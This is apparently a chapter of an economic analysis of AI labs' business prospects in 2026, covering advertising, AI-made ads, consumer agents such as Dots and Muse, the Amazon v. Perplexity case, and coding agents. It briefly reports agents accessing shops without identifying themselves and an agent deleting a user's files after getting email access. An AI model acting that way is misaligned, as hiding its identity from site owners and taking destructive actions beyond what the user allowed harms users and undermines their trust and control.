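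Anthropic loses little revenue by refusing to run ads. Even if Claude had 100 million free users and earned as much from each as ChatGPT does, ads would bring in $250 million a year, less than 0.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. Refusing ads also reassures the businesses that supply most of its revenue, which don't want a supplier with a commercial interest in their employees' conversations. OpenAI has about 1.1 billion non-paying users, and without ads it would earn nothing from them unless they subscribed or it found another way to charge for what they do in ChatGPT.

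## Who earns the money when AI makes the advertisements?

A brand pays to make an ad and then pays to show it. An agency, a studio or the brand's own staff make the ad. Google, Meta, a television channel or another owner of ad space charges for showing it, which the trade calls placement. AI has made ads much cheaper to make. Google and Meta sell placement, so they can afford to give ad-making tools away, and a lab that wants to charge for such tools has to compete with free ones.

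### Where a brand's money goes

Adweek's *Rethinking Working and Non-Working Spend* gives a rule of thumb that 70% of a campaign's budget goes to placement, 15% to agency fees and 15% to production. On a $1 million campaign, the owners of ad space would receive $700,000, and everyone who works on the ad would share the other $300,000.

Whole marketing budgets divide differently because they include salaries and software. Gartner surveyed 401 marketing leaders in early 2026, most at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. They put 31.4% of their budgets into paid media, 24.5% into staff, 19.4% into technology and 19.2% into agencies, according to MediaPost's *CMOs Find AI Helps Adapt To Lower Budgets* (2026). In another survey, 50 global brands spent an average of 19% of their marketing budgets on production, down from 24% before the pandemic (Forcetti, 2025, *WFA research reveals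 new trends showing how brands are responding to changes*). The surveys' production and agency categories overlap, since brands buy some of their production from agencies.

Agencies also handle much more money than they keep. Omnicom Media (2026) said it managed $107.3 billion of clients' ad spending, about 30% of the world market for media agencies. Most of that money goes to the owners of the ad space.

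### The tools that make the ads

Advantage+ is Meta's main set of automated ad tools. The advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some images or text, and the system decides who sees which version, where and at what price (Rijo (2026), *Explaining Advantage+*). Marketing Dive reported that in October 2025, ads run through Meta's automated tools were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $60 billion a year. That was nearly a third of Meta's ad revenue, and Meta earned it by selling ad placements, not by charging for the tools.

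In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to automate ads fully by the end of 2026. A brand would supply a product picture and a budget, and AI would make the ad and choose the audience. A year later, Meta announced an "end-to-end" suite for which advertisers need to provide only context and guidance (Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). In October 2026, it let its business assistant generate parts of an ad, update the targeting and change the budget. But Meta was still testing a way for brands to upload their strategy and style guidelines, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*. So, weeks before its deadline, Meta is close to its goal for a small shop with one product, but further from it for a large brand that is particular about wording and colours.

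Google has put its own image and video models, Nano Banana and Veo, into its ad-buying software. Google suggests using Nano Banana to show the same product against different backgrounds for fitness enthusiasts and city commuters, and Veo to animate the pictures. The software does not automatically suggest generated images for political or pharmaceutical ads, and advertisers cannot use it to generate children or well-known people (Google).

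Outside the platforms, OpenAI and Google charge for image generation by use, often to companies that build it into their own products. Since 2025, Adobe, which makes Photoshop, has let users of its Firefly service choose between its own models and those of Google and OpenAI. Agencies buy models too. The advertising group WPP agreed in October 2025 to spend $400 million on Google's technology over five years. That averages $80 million a year, which Google earns from its own ads in about two hours. In June 2026, Meta announced an integration with WPP and new creative tools (MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Creative Solutions, WPP Integration, Creator Platform* (2026)).

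AI is reducing employment at the advertising agencies that buy it. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* reports that agencies cut 8% of their jobs on average in 2025 and forecasts a 15% cut for 2026. It quotes the chief executive of one global group: "By 2028, we'll double profits and halve the people." Forrester says Omnicom, Publicis and WPP are using AI to trade media, and that several other agencies now buy ad space themselves and resell it to clients. This moves agencies closer to ad placement, where most of the money is.

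### Why a platform gives the tools away

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company that earns its profit on ink therefore has a reason to sell printers cheaply, even if this ruins companies that sell only printers. Meta has the same reason to offer ad-making tools cheaply, because it earns its profit on ad placement.

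Suppose a brand has $1 million for a campaign on one platform and, following Adweek's rule, budgets $150,000 of it for production. An AI lab offers a tool that does the production work for $50,000. The platform then offers an equally good tool for free, and the brand spends whatever it saves on more placement.

| | Human production | Lab's tool | Platform's free tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | $150,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
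| Agency fees | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Placement | $700,000 | $800,000 | $850,000 |

By making its tool free, the platform gets the $50,000 that would have gone to the lab. If the brand generates 10,000 images at 10 cents of compute each, the platform spends $1,000. The platform would also have earned $850,000 by charging $50,000 for the tool, but a free tool brings in advertisers who could not otherwise afford to advertise. If a shop has $2,000 to spend and a video costs $1,500 to make, it has $500 left for placement. With a free video, it can buy four times as much placement.

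The lab can still charge for its ads if they are better than the platform's free ones. The earlier formula for a leader's price applies, with the rival's price set to zero. If the lab's ads bring 1% more customers for each dollar of placement, the brand would pay up to about $8,400 for them, because it is spending about $850,000 on placement. But if the platform's ads perform better, the brand won't use the lab's tool even if it is also free.

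Brands may not spend all their savings on placement. Gartner's *CMO Spend in 2026* (2026) says that marketing leaders are shifting money to paid media by cutting agencies. The 2025 figures in Chief Marketer's *39% of CMOs Plan to Reduce Labor Costs and Cut Agency Allocations* show a smaller effect than that suggests. Between the two surveys, agencies' share of budgets fell by 1.5 percentage points and technology's by 3.0, while paid media's rose by 0.8 and staff's by 2.6, so platforms gained less of the money than the brands' own employees did.

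Taboola, which places ads on news sites, has used the same strategy since 2023. Its ad maker is free to advertisers and was built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight image model (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025, *AI in disguise*). OpenAI could charge Taboola for tokens, but it had no claim on what the advertisers spent.

### Do AI-made ads work better?

In the best-known field test, researchers at New York University and Emory University compared ads by human experts, the same ads edited by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. They ran the test on Google's network of banner ads (The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*). It covered 105,999 views, and 4.44% of people who saw a fully AI-made ad clicked on it, compared with 3.73% for the human ads, a gain of 19% (Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*). Editing human ads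 with AI brought no significant gain. The researchers think this is because a model that has to fit an existing design produces less realistic pictures.

Exner and colleagues studied a much larger sample, though the advertisers chose when to use AI. To make the comparison fair, the researchers looked at 4,633 Taboola ads in groups where the same advertiser had started both human and AI versions on the same day in the same campaign. On average, AI images got about as many clicks as human ones, and they did better only when they did not look like AI. Smaller and less experienced advertisers gained most, which fits Meta's reasons for giving tools to small shops.

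A third test, by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, used a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Their system generated background images, learned from the results which worked, and followed the company's brand rules. Its ads had an average click rate of 0.98%, against 0.65% for a professional designer's and 0.78% for those of an AI that aimed only at attractive pictures (INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026)). Eighteen months later, without further training, the system's ads had a click rate of 3.38%, against 3.24% for the company's new human-made ads. Its lead over human designers had fallen from about 50% to 4%, possibly because the human ads had improved or because what the system had learned was out of date.

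AI's cost advantage is clearest in video. In a randomised test on WhatsApp, AI-personalised videos raised engagement by 6 to 9 percentage points over generic videos and personalised images, and the researchers estimate that AI can cut the cost of producing video ads by about 90% (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025). That comparison mixes the effects of AI and personalisation, but few brands could pay people to film a separate video for each customer.

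The main evidence against AI ads comes from a study that predicted sales rather than measuring clicks. The research firm Ipsos and two professors at Syracuse University took ten brands' existing ads, all from before 2021, and had AI make a new version of each from the same brief. They showed the 20 ads to 3,000 Americans and used Ipsos' standard measures to predict short-term sales. The human ads scored 11 points above Ipsos' benchmark on average, and the AI ads scored 5 points below it (Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026)). AI did best with simple, product-led briefs and worst with storytelling and emotion.

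The study was small and predicted sales rather than measuring them. Its human-made ads came from big brands like Cheerios and Visa, whereas a small shop would be comparing AI's work with its own. Together, the tests suggest that AI is already good enough for ads that ask people to click and buy, which are the core of Google's and Meta's business, but brands that want a memorable film still have reason to pay people.

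Public dislike of AI ads is another risk. In a Gallup (2026) survey with Bentley University, 49% of Americans viewed businesses' use of AI to make ads negatively, and 19% positively. In the New York and Emory test, clicks fell by about 31.5% when people were told that AI had made the ad, which more than offset the gain. The European Union's AI Act will require labels on some AI content, which could make AI-made ads less effective there, whoever makes them.

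### Why results data are hard to copy

A platform knows which ads worked. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used this knowledge to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Advertisers often test several texts with the same picture and audience. For each pair of texts, Meta recorded which one got more clicks. It trained a second model to predict which text would get more clicks, then trained AdLlama to write texts that the second model scored highly.

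To test this, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. Over ten weeks in early 2024, advertisers with AdLlama had click rates 6.7% higher and created 18.5% more versions of their ads. The click gain is measured against another AI model, not human writers, and the evidence for it is not overwhelming (a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time). But both models started from the same small version of Meta's Llama 2, so the gain came from data on ad results rather than a more intelligent model. In the worked campaign, a 6.7% advantage would be worth more than the $50,000 the lab hoped to charge for its whole tool.

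A lab cannot get these data by buying tokens or distilling a rival's model. It may see the text of an ad that a customer wrote in its chatbot, but it cannot see the thousands of people who ignored the ad or run the tests that would reveal this. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such testing matters. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used AI to write 40 versions of a promotional email and tested them against 10 written by people, on 5.1 million recipients. Recipients opened the best AI version 45.1% more often than the best human one.

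That comparison favours AI, since the best of 40 attempts will usually beat the best of 10 even if the attempts are equally good on average. At most 22 of the 40 AI versions beat the average human one. The predictive model, which Meta had trained on earlier tests, was also bad at picking winners, and the email it ranked first finished 43rd of 50. AI produced some excellent emails among many mediocre ones, and only a test on real people could identify the excellent ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in advertising has moved from making ads to testing them, as the survey of scientists found in research. A platform with billions of users can run such tests continuously.

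The platforms' position has two weak points. First, AdLlama was a small model, and nobody has published a test of whether a frontier model could match it without results data. Second, Lee and colleagues trained the predictive model for the email test on past experiments from a single advertiser account, using an open-weight model small enough for any company to run. A large brand with many past tests could do the same with a lab's model, as the outdoor company did on a smaller scale. Small advertisers don't have enough data, so they will probably stay with the platforms' tools.

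### What is left for a lab

The simplest business is selling models to agencies, software makers and brands. A January 2026 survey of 387 marketers suggests that this market will grow quickly. The marketers expected AI solutions to rise from 7% to 17% of their non-media spending within two years, and agencies' core services to fall from 53% to 45%. For AI-driven ad production, 58% would consider an AI platform as a partner, compared with 36% for agencies owned by the big groups (BCG and Google's *The New Era of Marketing Partnerships* (2026)). Google sells AI platforms, so it has an interest in that result, and marketers often overestimate how fast they will change.

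Even if they are right, the sums are modest. On the $1 million campaign, 17% of the $300,000 spent outside placement is $51,000, up from $21,000, and all the AI suppliers would have to share it. The lab may be paid only for the tokens. Agencies will also resist high prices because their clients want the savings. In *Future of Agency Remuneration*, a survey by the World Federation of Advertisers, 58% of brands expected to pay agencies less for work that uses AI.

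Brands that advertise in many places are a better opportunity. A company that buys ads from Google, Meta, TikTok and Amazon wants the same look and message everywhere, but no platform has much reason to make good ads for rival platforms, and none sees the results of the whole campaign. The brand does, and it could share those results with an independent lab, giving the lab some of the data it lacks. A brand that had built its testing around one lab's model would also find it expensive to switch.

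The platforms can limit this business too, because the lab's software needs access to their ad systems. Meta is widening access for now, and in October it extended the links between its ad-buying software and outside AI tools (Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026)). It gains from this as long as the tools bring in more ad spending, but it could restrict them if one began moving budgets to Google.

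A lab could also charge for results, which 66% of the marketers in BCG and Google's survey ranked among their three preferred ways to pay. Charging for results is easier with ads than with drugs because the sales come within days. But the ad platform usually counts those sales, so the lab would depend on its competitor's figures.

OpenAI has another option because it sells ad placement in ChatGPT. It can create ads for its advertisers at no charge and earn the money back by charging to show them, as Meta does.

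## Who will control the personal agents that consumers use?

A personal agent runs errands for its user, such as booking a table, cancelling a subscription or buying a pair of shoes. To buy the shoes, it needs access to a phone or browser, an email account, a bank card and a shop's website, which are usually controlled by different companies. Any of those companies can refuse access, charge for it or offer its own agent.

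### What an agent needs

Suppose a user wants to replace a pair of running shoes for under $100. The user has to think of asking an agent, and the agent needs a model to plan the steps, access to the email that shows the last pair's size, and a way to pay. The shop has to give the agent access, and the user has to be able to reach the agent on a phone or computer to approve the purchase.

| What the agent needs | Who holds it |
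|---|---|
| A model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of open-weight models |
| The user's attention | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Apple |
| Accounts and payment | Users, who have to agree; email providers such as Google and Microsoft; banks and card networks |
| Permission from websites | Shops, airlines and banks |
| A place on the device | Apple and Google on phones; Microsoft, Apple and Google's Chrome browser on computers |

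Google is strong in every row except permission from websites. Meta has a model and billions of users but makes no phone software. Apple has the phones but buys its model from another company, and Amazon has the biggest shop. OpenAI has a model and an audience but has to negotiate for everything else.

### The agents on offer in December 2026

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, work inside ChatGPT and can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them on 29 September, along with a $500 monthly plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Until December, Dots required at least the $100-a-month Pro plan. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

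OpenAI first released Dots on its most expensive plans, partly because the agents use so much compute. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each one gets its own cloud computer. In early November Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, said a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI says it has now made that breakthrough. It sends easier tasks to cheaper models, and by its own measure GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday errands.

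A $20 monthly subscription still covers few long jobs. The 20-step job described earlier processes 2.1 million tokens, which would cost $4.20 at the $2 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol, so five such jobs would use up the fee. With a 90% discount on repeated text, like Moonshot's, each job would cost about 80 cents and the fee would cover 25. List prices include some profit, but a subscriber who gives a Dot several long jobs a day probably costs OpenAI more than $20 a month.

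Meta launched its agent, Muse, three weeks before Dots. It is free, and people use it through WhatsApp or its own app (The Rundown AI, *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition*). Like a Dot, it works on a separate cloud computer with its own browser (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That is a fast start for six weeks, although some account holders may not use it. Facebook alone had about 272 million monthly users in the two countries when Meta last published the figure, so fewer than 4% of Meta's potential customers there had signed up.

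Meta can afford to give Muse away at this size. If each user costs $5 a month to serve, 10 million users cost $600 million a year, or 0.3% of Meta's 2025 ad revenue. Meta could not do the same for all 3.58 billion people who use its apps every day, because that would cost $215 billion a year, more than its ad revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defends the $20 price by saying that Dots run on a "much more powerful model" than Muse (Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Well, that’s true, but’*). Because Muse is free, OpenAI can charge only for the difference in quality, for as long as that difference lasts.

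The three other large companies have built agents into products people already have. In January 2026, Google began letting Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, first for American subscribers on plans starting at $20 a month. In February, it let Gemini operate some ride-hailing and food-delivery apps on certain Samsung and Google phones. Siri comes with Apple's devices. Amazon includes its assistant, Alexa+, in a Prime membership, and has merged it with Rufus, the shopping assistant that 300 million customers used in 2025.

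| Assistant | Price to the user | Reported reach | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (OpenAI) | $20 a month or more | No count of users; nearly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT | ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams |
| Muse (Meta) | Free | More than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada | Its own app, WhatsApp |
| Gemini (Google) | Free; the agent in Chrome launched for subscribers | 1 billion users | Android phones, Chrome, its own app |
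| Siri (Apple) | Included with the device | 2.5 billion active Apple devices | iPhones, iPads, Macs |
| Alexa+ (Amazon) | Included with Prime, otherwise $20 a month | 300 million users of Rufus in 2025 | Speakers, Amazon's shop |

*Only the figure for Muse counts accounts with an agent. The others show how many people each company could offer one to.*

### Apple's agreement with Google

Apple chose to buy model technology from Google. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models, including those behind a more personal Siri, on Gemini. The models run on Apple's devices and on servers Apple controls, so Google supplies the technology without gaining a direct relationship with Apple's customers.

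Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. That is about 40 cents for each active Apple device, and Google earns $1 billion from ads in little more than a day. According to Bloomberg, Apple also considered Anthropic, but Google's terms made more financial sense. Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT since December 2024, and Bloomberg reported when Apple announced the feature that neither company was paying the other, because Apple thought the exposure was worth at least as much to OpenAI as cash.

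Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, about 20 times the reported price of the model. The larger payment is a share of the ad revenue from those searches, whereas a model brings in no revenue by itself. Even so, Apple received a large share of what its users were worth, while the model supplier got a modest fee. Apple is in the same position as the owner of the document program with one slot for a contract checker.

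A lab could escape this by making its own device. OpenAI is developing consumer hardware, but *Apple sues former partner OpenAI* reports that Apple accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets to do so. Even without the lawsuit, OpenAI would have to persuade people to carry another device with their phone or replace the phone.

### Phones, browsers and messaging apps

Apple isolates iPhone apps from one another, so ChatGPT cannot see a taxi app's screen or press its buttons. Siri can use actions that other apps choose to offer through Apple's software. Android gives apps more freedom, but Google sets the rules for what they may read and control. Apple and Google can therefore let their own assistants do things that rival assistants cannot.

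Dots and Muse avoid most of these limits by working in a browser on a cloud computer. They can keep working when the phone is off, but they can only use services with a website, and the user has to give them access to each account. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendars among the things these agents can use. Websites can also often recognise traffic from data centres, so they can block a cloud agent more easily than one on a customer's own phone.

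An agent in the user's own browser already has the user's logins. Chrome accounts for about two-thirds of web browsing worldwide, which gives Google's Gemini a large advantage. OpenAI released a browser called Atlas in October 2025 but has since shut it down. Perplexity, an AI search company, still has its browser Comet, which is the subject of the main court case on agents.

Messaging apps can also exclude rivals. In January 2026 Meta barred general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp, where Muse is now available. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. After the European Commission, the EU's competition authority, objected, Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee.

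### Shops, airlines and banks that block agents

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September 2026, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, that it appears to store customers' login details, and that people see products that don't reflect their shopping history (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage.

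Amazon's security concerns may be genuine, but it also has a commercial reason to object to outside agents. It earned about $69 billion from advertising in 2025, much of it from brands that pay to appear high in its search results. If an agent buys a $100 pair of shoes from an outside seller on Amazon, Amazon still collects its commission, typically $15, but an agent looking for the best pair has no reason to click on a sponsored listing. Amazon does not object to agents in general. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes Amazon's test of "Buy For Me", which buys products from other companies' websites inside Amazon's app.

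Other companies have followed. United Airlines restricted outside agents in November, both on its own site and through travel agencies. Its reasons include the risk of unintended purchases and the need for a person to confirm at check-in that bags contain nothing dangerous (United Airlines, *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). The second reason applies to check-in, not to buying a ticket. Schwab and JPMorgan also block agents, and Bank of America has told customers never to share passwords with them (Smalley, *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, 2026). The restaurant-booking service Resy threatens to delete the accounts of people who use agents (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

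Since September, Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, has instead let browser agents fill in its checkout and place the order once the buyer confirms it (Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*). Orders from AI shopping on Shopify are up 15-fold, though presumably from a tiny base. But Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reports tests in which checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents.

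### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's agents could not use Amazon's store. Browsers normally send websites a short label naming the software, but Comet's agent did not label itself as an agent, so Amazon could not easily block it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding the agent. In November, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

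On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon and destroy the data they had collected. She had earlier called the decision a close one. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case, then overturned it on 4 August.

The hacking law punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), the Ninth Circuit concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's agent as a tool. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches pages from Amazon. The agent sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but don't contact Amazon's servers themselves. The judges added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers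 liable to prosecution.

On 10 September the same court left that ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)), but the case continues in the lower court. On 21 September Amazon filed a new complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal, because the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and left open how they would rule on different facts.

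The ruling protects Perplexity from a charge of hacking, but it does not require Amazon to let agents in, and the judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It may not protect Dots and Muse at all, because they run on cloud computers that OpenAI and Meta provide, and those computers contact Amazon's. A court could still decide that the user is the one accessing the store, but OpenAI and Meta could not rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most, which was that its own machines did not contact Amazon's.

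### Who gets paid when an agent buys something?

If a shop does accept agents, a user can buy from it through ChatGPT Wallet after adding a card once. The Dot finds the shoes, and the user checks the item, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the Dot nor the shop sees the real number. The shop ships the shoes and remains responsible for returns (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

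On a $100 sale, the shop typically pays 2.9% plus 30 cents, or $3.20, to process the card. The customer's bank, the card network and the payment company share that fee. OpenAI takes no cut for now.

OpenAI tried to take a commission before with Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers, and later from other shops, without leaving the chat. The Information reported in January 2026 that Shopify's merchants would pay OpenAI 4% of each sale on top of the card fee. Few shops joined. A Walmart executive, Daniel Danker, told Wired that people bought items inside ChatGPT only a third as often as when they clicked through to Walmart's site. By March, OpenAI had redesigned ChatGPT's shopping around finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr.

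OpenAI's 4% fee was low by the standards of online selling. Amazon's commission on shoes is 15%, and the shop in OpenAI's advertising example spent $33 on ads for every $100 it sold. But shops pay that much to get customers they would not otherwise have had. If a shop keeps $30 of a $100 sale after buying the goods, the card fee and OpenAI's 4% leave it $22.80, which is a good deal for a new customer. If the customer would have come anyway, the shop loses the $4 it pays OpenAI.

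OpenAI therefore seems better placed to charge shops for advertising than for checkout. Shopify merchants can now advertise directly in ChatGPT (Nichols, 2026, *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*). Checkout fees would become important only if people did much of their shopping through agents. At a 4% fee, a user who bought $500 of goods a year through a Dot would bring in $20, eight times what ads now earn per ChatGPT user but only as much as one month of Plus. OpenAI would have to handle $50 billion of purchases a year to earn $2 billion in fees.

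OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. The agent would then choose the shop as well as the product, so shops would have more reason to pay for its recommendation. But they would be paying to influence a choice that users trust the agent to make. Placing ads below a chatbot's answer is meant to avoid this conflict of interest.

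### Competition rules on defaults and access

In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for defaults, but he barred exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualifying competitors, which can include AI companies. He later limited default contracts to one year. Both sides appealed.

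Phone makers can therefore put ChatGPT next to Gemini, and OpenAI can bid every year to be the default. OpenAI would struggle to win, because an average ChatGPT user brings in at most about $20 a year from subscriptions and $2.50 from ads, while Google earns roughly $82 per user, so Google can afford to pay more than three times as much for the same customer.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further. It applies to companies the European Commission has named as gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Gatekeepers have to make defaults easy to change. Apple and Google also have to give other companies free access to the phone features their own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings, due to take six months, to specify how Google must open the Android features behind Gemini to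 rival AI services. Full access would let a Dot on an Android phone operate other apps as Gemini can. But Apple has responded to similar demands by withholding some new features from European users.

Neither set of rules requires a shop or an airline to sell to an agent. The European law lets people transfer their data from a gatekeeper to a service of their choice, which could help an agent read someone's Amazon orders. European payment law already requires banks to let licensed companies read accounts and start payments if the customer agrees. No equivalent law requires United or Amazon to let an agent buy tickets or goods for a customer.

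### Do memory and habit give OpenAI its own distribution?

OpenAI might not need ChatGPT to be a default assistant if people already use it out of habit and it remembers enough about them that switching would be a nuisance. The best evidence for this view is ChatGPT's audience, which grew from 900 million weekly users in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026), to 1.2 billion by November (OpenAI). ChatGPT is not the default assistant on any major phone, so most of those people sought it out. No other independent lab has attracted a similar audience.

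Instant Checkout is the best evidence against the view that ChatGPT's very large audience will give OpenAI control of consumer agents. Many people were already using ChatGPT to research products, but they did not buy there. The habit of asking ChatGPT questions evidently does not carry over to buying through it, at least while the shop's own page is one click away. Dots may do better because they do the work themselves, which makes them more useful than a payment button. But 10 million people tried Muse within six weeks, and most of them could already have used ChatGPT, so they did not feel tied to one assistant.

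Memory is also easy to move. In March 2026, Anthropic and Google added tools for importing what another assistant knows about a user. The user asks ChatGPT to write down everything it remembers and pastes the answer into Claude or Gemini. Reconnecting accounts and cards takes longer. If the whole move takes an hour that the user values at $30, switching from a $20-a-month agent to an equally good free one would make up for that hour in six weeks. Google depends even less on an assistant's memory, because its users may have years of email, appointments and journeys stored with it before they ask Gemini anything.

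Trust may do more to keep users from switching. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, said an agent built on OpenClaw, the open-source program Muse is modelled on, deleted files after getting access to Yue's email. A user who has gone a year without such an accident has a good reason not to try a new agent, even a free one. This favours whichever company reaches users first, but OpenAI, Meta and Google all released their agents within the same year.

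A small shop that struggles to find customers will readily adjust its website for an agent that could bring in some of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, and OpenAI has published a guide for doing so. Customers already come to Amazon and United directly, so OpenAI would have to pay those companies to accept its agents, or become so popular that they would lose sales by turning the agents away.

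## Can the labs hold the market for workplace agents?

Employers can give agents access to company code, files and accounts, so workplace agents are refused access less often than agents that shop on Amazon. The labs already earn money from workplace agents, especially in programming. Outside programming, much of a company's information is stored in software from Microsoft, Google or Salesforce, which all sell their own agents.

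### Why programmers came first

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in much the same way. A programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error and tries again. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build*, the announcement of a competing tool, describes a planning mode in which the user can approve or rewrite the agent's plan, or comment on single steps, before the agent starts. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what the model sees, which commands it can run and when it has to ask for permission.

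Programmers could adopt these tools without waiting for their employers or an incumbent. The code is usually on their own computers, and installing an agent takes one command and a subscription. They can check much of the work within minutes by running tests.

A 2026 survey by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, fits this explanation. Claude Code had become the most used AI coding tool, and at small startups 75% of respondents used it, against 42% for its competitor Cursor, according to COR Summit. At companies with more than 10,000 employees, 56% used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Those companies buy through purchasing departments, which often already have a contract with GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary, so Microsoft's sales force and existing contracts still help it there.

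Anthropic last published Claude Code's revenue separately in February 2026, when its run rate had passed $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's total. OpenAI does not publish Codex's revenue. The best evidence on market share comes from Ramp, which can see what customers buy through its company cards and bill payment service. Tech Jack Solutions reports from Ramp's data that Claude Code accounted for about 50% of spending on AI coding tools by May 2026.

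| Tool | Owner | Models it runs | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Claude | About 50% of AI coding spending on Ramp, May 2026 |
| Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI's | More than 4 million weekly users, April 2026 |
| Cursor, now Grok Build | SpaceX | Grok and several other labs' | About 26% of AI coding spending on Ramp, May 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | Several labs' | 4.7 million paying subscribers, January 2026 |

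A count of public code makes Claude Code's lead look much larger. Amplifying (2026) attributed 225.8 million contributions on GitHub to AI agents by 1 December, 83% of them to Claude Code. But the index counts Codex's work in pull requests, which are proposals that can each contain many small changes, while it counts other agents' small changes individually. If a typical pull request contained ten changes, the index would understate Codex's work tenfold. It also leaves out private code, which is most of what companies pay for.

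Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated, by comparison with freelance job postings, that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. If estimates of price declines are right, the price of a fixed level of ability fell by more than half over the same seven months. Customers therefore kept most of the gain, unless they moved to newer and more expensive models, as many did.

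### Cursor and its suppliers

Anysphere built a large business on other companies' models. Its code editor, Cursor, had a good harness and let users choose between models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Cursor's annualised revenue at about $4 billion around the time of the sale, with a gross margin of about -20%. That means Cursor spent roughly $4.8 billion a year to serve customers who paid it $4 billion.

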